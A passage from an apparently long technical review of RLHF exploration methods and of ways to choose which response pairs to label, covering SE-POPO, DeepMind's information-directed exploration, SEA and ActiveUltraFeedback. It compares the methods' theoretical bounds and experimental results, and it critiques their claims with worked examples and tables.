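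One such method is exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024. It adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, so the learner looks for scores that fit the comparisons and also allow a policy to earn a high reward. The learner therefore tends to overestimate the scores of responses it has little data about, and the policy generates more of them. XPO's guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the score range, and Xie and colleagues asked whether any method could avoid this. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the guarantees for XPO and two similar methods still depend exponentially on some parameters.

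Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness in how these methods collect data. Several earlier methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison, even with responses that are far from the best, so the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further. The abstract of the published version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, gives questions with objectively correct answers as an example of such lopsided preferences.

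Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. The first is to base the bonus on the probability of winning. The learner looks for scores that fit the comparisons and also predict a high win rate for the policy against the sampler, the policy that supplies the other response. Since a win rate can't exceed 100%, raising the score of a response that already wins almost every time barely increases the bonus. Chen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in win rate against a fixed sampler grows only with √T, without an exponential factor.

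However, a high win rate against the sampler doesn't guarantee a high score. If the sampler's responses score 10 points below the best ones, the best policy beats the sampler 99.995% of the time, and a policy only 5 points better than the sampler wins 99.3% of the time. A learner with the second policy would need a great many comparisons to detect that it could gain another 5 points.

SE-POPO also replaces the sampler at intervals. When the learner has found a policy that wins nearly as often as possible, that policy becomes the new sampler. In the example, the best policy would now win 99.3% of the time, while a policy no better than the new sampler would win only half the time, so the learner again has a clear difference to learn from. As in a chain of comparisons through intermediate options, the learner covers a large gap in several steps. The proof requires a gain of only about one point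 per interval, so it uses about R intervals. Once the policy is at most one point ahead of the sampler, its shortfall in score is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate, and κ no longer appears.

### Is R⁷ better than an exponential?

The number of comparisons that SE-POPO needs to bring the average shortfall below ε is of order

mR⁷/ε²

apart from logarithms and a term for the number of candidate reward functions. The exponent comes from adding up several losses. One factor of R comes from converting win rates into scores, another from errors that build up over the R intervals, and a third from the cost of a bad response, which can be as much as R. The shortfall is therefore proportional to R³/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in an interval, and n has to grow with R⁶. Multiplying by the number of intervals gives R⁷.

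A polynomial in R is smaller than an exponential only when R is large enough. If a regret bound contains κ√T, the number of comparisons needed for a given average regret contains κ², which is about e^(2R), so R⁷ is better compared with e^(2R) than with e^R. R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) once R exceeds about 6.6. It exceeds e^R until R is about 21, and at R = 10 it is 10 million, compared with 22,000 for e^R.

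The next table lists how many comparisons each bound requires for an average regret of 0.1 per round with ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Score range | Older bound, κm√T | SI-CDB | GINOP | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 910,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 6 | 1.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 4.3 million | 280 million |
| 10 | 4.9 trillion | 12 trillion | 220 million | 10 billion |
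| 20 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.9 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

At a range of 10, GINOP's bound is much lower than SE-POPO's, although only GINOP's contains κ. SE-POPO's bound becomes lower at a range of about 18, where an option at the bottom of the range would beat one at the top about once in 66 million comparisons. Few applications are likely to need a model that distinguishes probabilities this small.

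The features in the last column also mean something different, because the main theorem for SE-POPO assumes that choice probabilities, not scores, are weighted sums of m features. A problem with ten score features could need many more such features because the sigmoid link is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues extend their result beyond weighted sums with a more general measure of complexity. The table is therefore only a rough guide, and the omitted constants could change the order.

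### Testing SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3, using a reward model as the simulated rater. They compared it with XPO and with iterative DPO, which adds no bonus and explores through the policy's randomness. Each method went through three rounds of collecting comparisons and training. The same reward model then judged the results on held-out prompts and on prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test of chatbot answers. The last column gives AlpacaEval 2.0's own score, which comes from a different AI judge and adjusts for length.

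| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

SE-POPO came first on all three measures, but on the held-out prompts it led XPO by only 0.3 percentage points and DPO by about one point. The comparison has no margins of error, so we can't tell whether such small differences would hold if the training were repeated. The lead was larger with the other judge, but Chen and colleagues put little weight on that result because they expect the same kind of rater in training and in use. On nine academic tasks, SE-POPO was best in four, DPO in three and XPO in two.

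The experiment doesn't test the main theoretical claim. Testing it would require varying the score range and measuring how many comparisons each method needs to reach a given quality.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the sampler alone by training two models with iterative DPO. The first model learned from comparisons between two responses from the current policy, and the second from comparisons between one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy. After the third round, the first model won 91.2% of comparisons with the starting model and the second won 89.4%.

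The average rewards differed much more. The paper prints −2.63 for the model trained on two current responses and −0.02 for the other, but these numbers appear to be swapped. According to the text, using the starting policy held back improvement. The DPO model in the main experiment also had an average reward of −0.02, and its win rate was almost the same as that of the model trained on two current responses. If the numbers are swapped, using two current responses raised the average reward by 3.3 points between the second and third rounds, while the mixed method raised it by only 1.5. A difference of 2.6 points in average reward would then correspond to less than two percentage points in win rate, as we would expect when both models are so far ahead of the starting model that the win rate is close to saturation.

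The result supports using a strong sampler, but it doesn't show that both responses should always come from the current policy. As that policy becomes more consistent, its responses may become so similar that the learner is already sure of the gap between them, and comparing them then teaches it little even where the slope is steep. SE-POPO's theory keeps the sampler fixed within each interval, so it doesn't rely on the latest policy for both responses.

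### Simpler bonuses, or none

The method Chen and colleagues tested is also simpler than the one they first describe. Calculating the full bonus requires generating new responses from the policy during every training step, which was too slow with their equipment, so they kept only the part that makes the sampler's responses less likely. They prove that this changes the guarantee little if the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is small. As a side effect, the bonus encourages longer responses. On AlpacaEval, SE-POPO's responses were about 4% longer than DPO's, and XPO's, whose bonus has a similar effect, were almost as long as SE-POPO's.

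Zhang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration For Online Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, argue that many such bonuses also have a statistical problem, because they depend on an average over the policy's own responses that is hard to estimate reliably from few past comparisons. Their method instead calculates an uncertainty bonus from the data already collected. This is closer to GINOP and SI-CDB, where the bonus depends on how well past comparisons determine a particular gap.

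A learner can also do without a bonus. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*, study learners that act on their current best estimates. Their analysis uses a general preference model, which doesn't require the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike SE-POPO, it targets the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

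The penalty helps because it keeps the policy random. With a penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/w), so it never rules out a response completely. If w is 1, scoring 3 points lower than another response makes a response about 20 times less likely relative to the other than it was at the start. A learner that follows its current estimates will therefore still show some responses it considers worse, and can find out if it was wrong about them.

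How much exploration the penalty provides depends on the score range and the penalty's weight, w. For a score gap of 10, the lower-scoring response's relative probability falls by a factor of about 22,000 if w is 1, and by a factor of e^100 if w is 0.1. SE-POPO's theory requires w to shrink as the number of comparisons grows, so it can't rely on the penalty to ensure that unlikely responses are still sampled.

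## Experiments with simulated raters: exploring while a language model trains

In a DeepMind study from March 2026, Asghari and colleagues test how many fewer labels a learner needs if it chooses its pairs well while a language model trains. Their method, information-directed exploration, explores by choosing which pairs to send to the rater, whereas SE-POPO adds an exploration bonus to the policy's training.

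### The experiment

The policy starts as a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons. The simulated rater is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it chooses between answers at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The team wanted the rater's preferences to be too complex for a 9-billion-parameter model to copy easily, because they expect human preferences to be too.

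The training set has 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, and the rater judges one pair of answers for each. Another 1,000 prompts are for tuning and 1,000 are for the final test. In the test, the trained policy and the starting policy each answer every prompt, always taking the most probable next token. The win rate is the simulated rater's average probability of choosing the trained policy's answer, so a policy that has learned nothing scores 50%.

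The study compares offline, periodic and online RLHF with information-directed exploration. Online RLHF sends the rater a random pair of the policy's sixteen responses, so it differs from information-directed exploration mainly in how it chooses the pair.

Both of these algorithms rely on a reward model. When the team updated the policy directly from the choices, as DPO does, the results were better than offline RLHF but well short of online RLHF. A reward model also lets the policy train on more pairs than the rater labels. For every batch of 64 labels, the policy trains on 512 pairs ordered by the reward model, half of them from prompts the rater doesn't judge in that batch.

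Earlier online methods had a tendency to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues add a small constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. For each ordered pair, the learner changes the probability of the first response in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that the first response beats the second. Each pair also appears in reverse order. If p is 70%, the two responses get signals of +0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge, and +0.25 and −0.15 with an ε of 0.05. A lower learning rate also delayed the collapse, but the policy then learned less.

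### From sixteen responses to one query

For each prompt, information-directed exploration works as follows.

1. The policy writes sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads, small networks that each turn a response into a score, predicts the choice probability for every pair.
3. The learner calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for each pair.
4. It sends the pair with the largest variance to the rater.

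The variance is close to zero if all the heads predict about 50%, or if they all predict about 98%. If half predict 20% and half predict 80%, the variance is 0.09, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The learner therefore looks for pairs on which the heads' predictions differ, rather than pairs for which they all predict about 50%.

The ensemble is a type of epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input that selects one of several plausible reward functions. Here the input is a number from 0 to 100. Zero selects the ordinary reward model, which is used to train the policy. Each other number has its own pair of small networks, whose outputs are added to the ordinary reward. One network in the pair has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the comparisons. The random weights make the reward functions differ at first. On responses like those in the data, each learning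 network can offset the fixed network it is paired with, so the reward functions converge there but still differ elsewhere. All the pairs share one copy of the large network, so they add less than 5% to its parameters.

The paper illustrates the rule with a prompt that asks whether a remark about getting water from food is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." A second prompt asks why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933. The two answers in the least informative pair are almost the same sentence, while those in the most informative pair reach the same conclusion but support it with different explanations.

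Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs using the ensemble's initial weights, before training it on any labels. At that stage the heads differ only in their random weights, so their predictions will tend to differ most on pairs of responses that Gemma represents very differently. The examples show that the rule avoids near-duplicates, but not which pairs it chooses once the heads have learned something about the rater.

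### Why the rule avoids saturated pairs

Suppose the heads' estimates of a gap are centred on d with variance V. Near d, a small difference in the gap changes the choice probability by σ'(d) times as much, so

variance of the choice probability ≈ σ'(d)² V

The information gain is approximately ½σ'(d)V, which contains the slope only once, so the variance rule gives large gaps much less weight than information gain does. The next table compares pairs with the same small V, with the value of an even match set to 100.

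| Gap d | Local slope | Information gain | Variance of the choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 42 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.00247 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The difference is also large without the approximation. In the earlier examples, the expected information gain was four times as high when the learner's candidate values for a gap were +0.2 and −0.2 as when they were 5 and 7. Under the variance rule, the first case scores about 300 times as high as the second.

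Squaring the slope loses little information when the useful pairs have moderate gaps. In the car park example, the variance rule selects a gap of 1.54 instead of 2.4, and each answer gives 79% of the maximum Fisher information. Like information gain, the rule gives a pair of identical responses a value of zero.

### The tenfold gain

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This saving comes from both updating the policy as labels arrive and choosing which pairs to label. Online RLHF, which makes only the first change, has a much higher win rate than offline RLHF but a lower one than information-directed exploration, so both changes help. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, likewise concludes that periodic and plain online RLHF improve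 on offline RLHF but don't match information-directed exploration.

The paper gives a number only for the combined reduction in labels from online updating and choosing pairs. The two factors multiply, so if online updating alone reduced the labels needed by a factor of three, choosing pairs would reduce them by a further factor of a little over three. Periodic RLHF can't help separate the two effects at 20,000 labels, because it collects the same data as offline RLHF until it first retrains, after 400 batches (25,600 labels).

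The comparison between random and chosen pairs mostly isolates the effect of choosing the pairs. Information-directed exploration also uses a larger reward head than online RLHF, but Asghari and colleagues report that a head of this type didn't improve the other algorithms. However, online RLHF trains the policy on the same pair it sends to the rater. If information-directed exploration does too, as the paper's description suggests, some of its advantage may come from training the policy on more varied pairs, and not only from better reward estimates.

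Outside researchers would find it hard to check these results, because the paper says it isn't meant to contain enough detail to reproduce them. It also says that the team developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so the size of the saving depends on how good a version of offline RLHF they found.

### Extrapolating to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would match offline RLHF on a billion labels after only a million. This thousandfold gain comes from extending two fitted curves of the form

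w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The gap between the win rate and 100%, which we can call the shortfall, is 50% at n = a. After that, multiplying the number of labels by ten divides the shortfall by 10^b.

If two methods have different values of b, the gain grows as a power of n. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500. The projection therefore depends heavily on how accurately the experiment determines the two values of b.

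It also extends the curves a long way, since a million labels is five times the size of the training set and a billion is 5,000 times. The formula assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, but some prompts leave no room for improvement. If both policies answer the water question with "Positive", the rater is equally likely to choose either, however many labels the learner has collected. With a ceiling below 100%, both curves would flatten earlier than the formula predicts.

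A large saving in labels can also correspond to a modest difference in quality. If offline RLHF had b = 0.1, it would need ten times as many labels to raise its win rate from 80% to 84%, and a thousand times as many to reach 90%. A method that reached 90% with the original number of labels would have a thousandfold gain, mostly because offline RLHF improves so slowly. The tenfold figure was measured in this simulator, but the thousandfold figure is an untested forecast.

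### How the choice of rule matters

Two years earlier, several members of the same team had found a method that eventually outperformed the variance rule. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the learner sent a pair of them to a simulated rater. In the final test, the system used whichever of 100 responses its reward model scored highest. The variance rule, which they called infomax, did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which here compares the responses that two randomly drawn heads score highest.

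Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that could be the best, and it matched the win rate achieved with 30,000 random pairs using about a tenth as many labels. Random pairs were at a particular disadvantage in this experiment because they consisted of typical responses, while the test depended on recognising the best of 100.

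In the 2026 study, the policy improves during training, and the variance rule chooses among only sixteen of its latest responses. Few of these are likely to be as poor as the worst of 100 from a fixed model, which may explain why the rule works better in this study. We can't tell whether double Thompson sampling would still beat the variance rule, because the study doesn't include that method.

In an independent study, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) separately measured the benefits of online training and of choosing pairs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation task. At every size, online training with ordinary pairs from the current policy needed fewer labels than offline training. Their method, SEA, needed between a fifth and half as many labels as the ordinary online method. SEA takes the response that one randomly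 drawn head of an ensemble scores highest, then pairs it with the response whose probability of being preferred to it varies most across the ensemble.

SEA also trains the policy on some pairs labeled by its own reward model. In tests with the smallest model, choosing pairs and adding these labels both improved the results, so choosing pairs explains only part of the twofold to fivefold saving. That saving is still a better guide to the value of choosing pairs than a comparison with offline training.

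Liu and colleagues then compared rules for choosing pairs. Double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during training, which matters if real users have to read them. SEA's mixed rule produced the best final policy, followed by a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain score gap, with double Thompson sampling last. The uncertainty rule uses V without the slope, so it doesn't avoid saturated pairs. The results suggest that a learner with paid raters should choose pairs based on both how good the responses are and how much it can learn from them.

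*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tested a very different rule, active preference learning (APL), which selects the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest estimated score gap. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, training on APL's pairs produced no higher win rates than training on random pairs, and each update took about 20 times as long. This isn't surprising in terms of information, because the pairs with the largest estimated gaps are the most saturated. Liu and colleagues had already found that APL's advantage over ordinary online training disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters. APL did prevent some training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model from damaging its general abilities.

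Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, report a more positive result from November. Their method sends the rater only prompts on which the reward heads disagree about the best response, and the ensemble labels the rest. It also excludes pairs for which the average entropy of the heads' predictions exceeds 0.6 nats. This removes pairs for which every head predicts close to 50%, but keeps a pair if half the heads predict 10% and half predict 90%. With models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO had higher win rates than SEA for the same number of labels, and beat online DPO by more. The paper cites the DeepMind study but doesn't test that study's algorithm, so its results support using reward ensembles but don't confirm the tenfold figure.

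These methods work only if disagreement among the heads reflects what the learner doesn't know. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compared the predictions of a five-member ensemble with known labels. The ensemble was right on 92% of comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth and 59% in the highest-variance tenth. High variance therefore helps predict errors, although part of this pattern may come from nearly even pairs, on which any model makes more mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared training on high-disagreement prompts with training on random prompts, using three runs for each. Training on high-disagreement prompts did better by 0.023 on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

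### What simulated raters leave out

The result of Pukdee and colleagues implies that if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a learner that selects its pairs could end up with different scores from one that uses random pairs. This problem would not show up in an experiment whose rater follows the formula, such as DeepMind's.

The same simulated rater provides the training comparisons and scores the final test. If it has a bias that people don't share, such as a preference for a certain style, a policy that learns this bias gets a higher win rate. More efficient exploration might even help the policy find the bias sooner. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as the rater, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points.

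Changing the rater can also change how methods rank. Liu and colleagues mainly used a reward model as the rater, which always chose the response with the higher score. When they replaced it with the language model GPT-4o mini, SEA still came first, but APL fell behind ordinary online training, which it had beaten with the smallest model, and XPO moved ahead of ordinary online training.

Simulated raters reproduce average preferences better than individual ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human rankings of language models from 497 participants and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of average scores. But the simulated raters predicted individual people's rankings less accurately than those people's own repeated judgements did. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), AI judges matched a particular person's verdict 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared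 with 33% for random guessing. Giving the judges examples of that person's past judgements raised these figures by only one to three percentage points. A learner in a real project gets its labels from individuals, so simulated raters that match the average may still produce labels with unrealistic noise.

Large score gaps may also be rarer in these experiments than the theory of saturation assumes. Dwaracherla and colleagues report that their simulated rater, asked the same question twice, gave the same answer 62% of the time on average. If all pairs had the same score gap, that gap would be about 1.1, where the slope is still three-quarters of its maximum. Even a pair with 90% agreement, two standard deviations above the average, has a gap of only about 2.9. The 2026 study uses a different rater and reports no comparable figure. Its results show that the variance rule can save labels, but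 not whether it does so by avoiding saturated pairs.

No published study appears to have repeated the DeepMind experiment with human raters by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from simulated control tasks, where a rater judges which of two stretches of behaviour is better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published in September 2026, mainly used artificial labels that always favoured the stretch with the higher total reward. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods it tested did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. None predicted the human choices well either, so the failure may be due to the reward models rather than the choice of pairs.

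The simulated rater is also equally sensitive on every question and never gets tired. The variance rule may select comparisons that people find unusually hard, such as the two long explanations of the gold order, which take much more effort to compare than two one-word answers. If raters were half as sensitive on the chosen pairs, the learner would need about four times as many labels for small gaps, which would cancel most or all of the twofold to fivefold saving in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

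## Experiments on choosing which pairs to label

Thirty responses to one prompt make 435 pairs, and a training set can contain tens of thousands of prompts, so a project can label only a small share of the pairs. To compare ways of choosing them, researchers generate a pool of responses, let each method pick its pairs, and train the same kind of model on each set of labels. In most experiments a reward model or language model supplies the labels, because having people judge every pair that some method might pick would cost too much. In the earlier calculations, the best gap was zero for measuring the gap itself, about 2.4 for estimating a shared parameter, and as large as possible for finding the direction of a preference. The experimental results disagree just as much about which pairs are best to label.

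### Fisher information applied to reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply D-optimal design to reward models in *Reviving The Classics*, and they recommend moderate gaps and wide coverage. Their reward model is a small network with three hidden layers. Its input is an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and a response. The features for the information matrix M come from the network's last hidden layer.

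The learner wants the batch of pairs that gives M the largest determinant, but there are far too many possible batches to check. It therefore calculates M as if it had labelled the whole pool, and works out how much the determinant depends on each pair. For a pair with feature difference z and estimated gap d, the derivative is

det(M) × σ'(d) zᵀM⁻¹z

The learner labels the pairs with the highest values. Since det(M) is the same for every pair, their ranking depends on the slope times the variance of the gap, as in the greedy rule. A "past-aware" version also includes the information from earlier labels in M. The approximation treats each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs can both rank near the top even though labeling the second adds little information beyond the first.

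Shen and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompt sets. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters generated ten responses to each of 40,000 training prompts. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 pairs, and chose between 125 and 1,000 of them to label. An existing reward model labeled the chosen pairs and provided the correct scores for the test. The team measured how well the trained reward model ranked responses, and how good its top choice was, on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each.

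The paper compared eight methods, with five runs of each. Both D-optimal versions did better than the others on both sets of prompts and varied less between runs. The paper presents the results as learning curves and doesn't state how many labels the method saves.

Of the methods that did worse, one picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, another picks the pairs with the largest estimated gap, and a third maximises coverage but ignores the slope. So neither a steep slope nor wide coverage was enough on its own. The experiment doesn't identify a best gap, though, because no method held the gap fixed. "Moderate" describes the gap that typically results from balancing slope and coverage.

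Smaller batches, with retraining after each one, improved the D-optimal results. The learner then chooses pairs using more recent estimates of the gaps, and it may also choose fewer near-duplicates.

Shen and colleagues also let the learner compare responses to different prompts. This helped in most cases, most of all for the method that chooses pairs with predictions near 50%. A likely reason is that responses with nearly equal scores are often similar when they answer the same prompt, but can have very different features when they answer different prompts. A person may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem, but a reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, so the results don't reflect that difficulty.

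### Close pairs in ranking experiments

Some ranking methods pair items that seem evenly matched. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested one such method, Swiss InfoGain, in simulations with 100 items. It adapts the Swiss system from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar results, by pairing items whose estimated win probability is close to 50%. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while fitting the Bradley–Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 to outperform it.

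The choice of pairs alone can't explain a sevenfold saving. With the score range and the rule for ties in this simulation, an even match gives at most about twice as much Fisher information about the gap between two scores as a random pair. Much of the difference probably comes from how the study fits the scores.

Evenly matched pairs lose their advantage when the answers are very noisy. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 5 to 25 items in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, rankings were more accurate when pairs were chosen to spread the estimated scores further apart, relative to their uncertainty.

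In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) avoid pairs of items that are almost identical or have too little in common, because they assume people answer unreliably in both cases. Their method calculates an ideal pair, then searches only the real pairs that resemble it. On summaries of Reddit posts, it predicted one user's choices about as well as a search of the whole pool and selected each pair much faster, but it did not reduce the number of labels needed. The study did not measure whether very different items are hard to compare.

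### Choosing pairs by their expected difference in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead look for pairs with a large gap in quality. They start from the "delta learning hypothesis", which another team proposed in 2025. It holds that a policy learns more from the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses than from the quality of either one.

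Their pool contains responses from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 reward heads gives each response a range of plausible scores, centred on the heads' average. The team proposes two rules for choosing one pair per prompt, which we illustrate with four responses.

| Response | Plausible scores |
|---|---|
| A | 3 to 5 |
| B | 0 to 6 |
| C | −3 to −1 |
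| D | −5 to 3 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible win probability. This probability rises with the gap between the two scores, so the learner takes the response with the highest upper limit and the one with the lowest lower limit, here B and D. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from that response's range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. It would pick A and C 42% of the time, A and D 25%, B and C 21%, and B and D the rest of the time. Ordinary double Thompson sampling takes the highest score in both draws, so it would nearly always compare A with B.

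The judge, the language model Qwen 3 235B, rates each chosen response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the response with the higher average wins. The learner retrains the ensemble after each batch of 64 prompts.

The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. For each selection rule, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested it on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The gap is the average difference between the judge's ratings of the preferred and rejected responses.

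| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gap | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
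| Infomax | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |

The last three rules come from research on dueling bandits. Infomax picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, much like the variance rule, and MaxMinLCB pairs a response that looks reliably good with its strongest rival. The four rules whose pairs had the largest gaps gave by far the largest gains after DPO. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. Much of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs.

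The advantage for reward models is much less certain. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of the active rules on the benchmarks in the table, separately for DPO and for reward models, so the best figures are probably partly due to luck. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains after DPO were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still far ahead of random pairs. For reward models the averages were 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs.

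The ranking also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, both new rules remained among the best and needed fewer labels. Random pairs did remarkably well with these methods, but only on large data sets. Pairs from large and small Qwen models did much worse than with DPO.

### When random pairs do as well

Choosing pairs at random gave better results than all three bandit rules after DPO, and better results than two of the three for reward models. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, with average ratings above 4.5 for both members of a pair, but the two responses were so similar in quality that the policy learned little from the difference. Infomax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. The best models almost always got high ratings, so the ensemble's predictions for them had little uncertainty.

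The experiments by Oh and colleagues are harder to reconcile with these results, because APL also looks for large gaps and did no better than random pairs. Its one clear benefit was that it protected the general abilities of the 2-billion-parameter model, sometimes by a large margin. When a safety reward model was the rater, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs (standard deviation between runs 15.9) and rose by 0.1 points with APL (standard deviation 0.4). When GPT-5 mini was the rater for harmlessness, APL preserved more of the models' general abilities, but random pairs gave higher win rates.

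Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own responses are already so informative that choosing among them adds little. But they tested only one selection rule, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from other rules.

### Filtering pairs that already have labels

Researchers also use gaps to discard pairs from data sets that raters have already labelled. This reduces the work of training rather than labelling, and the choice of which pairs to keep can depend on the raters' answers.

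Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select pairs using the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO. This reward is the scaled log ratio that replaces the score in DPO. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's, and they keep the pairs with the smallest gaps. They tested the method on four data sets, one with human preferences and three with synthetic ones, by training both reward models and policies on the selected pairs. With 10% of the pairs, it did better than five other selection methods, and it beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

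Three other papers favour large gaps:

- *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorts the responses to each prompt by their rewards. DPO usually worked best when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one two below, which also beat pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, though no choice of pairs left a model worse than it started.
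- *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested image generators. A reward model scored the images for each prompt, which gave six pairs. DPO improved fastest and furthest on the pairs with the largest gaps, and slowest on those with the smallest. Using all the pairs gave results in between.
- *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that pairs with large gaps speed up DPO if those gaps agree with the current policy.

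These papers measure the gap in different ways. Qi and colleagues use the implicit reward of a trained policy, while the two experiments that favour large gaps use a separate reward model. Qi and colleagues also keep the sign, so when their model disagrees with a pair's label, the gap is negative and ranks as especially small.

The sign of the gap can make a large difference. Suppose the model gives each of 100 pairs a gap of 2 and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The raters will choose the weaker response in about 12 of these pairs, and a filter that keeps the smallest tenth will keep only pairs from those 12. A learner trained on them would learn to score the weaker responses higher. The filter worked well in practice, so in many of the pairs it kept, probably either the model was wrong and the label right, or the gap was close to zero.

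### Estimating scores and training a policy

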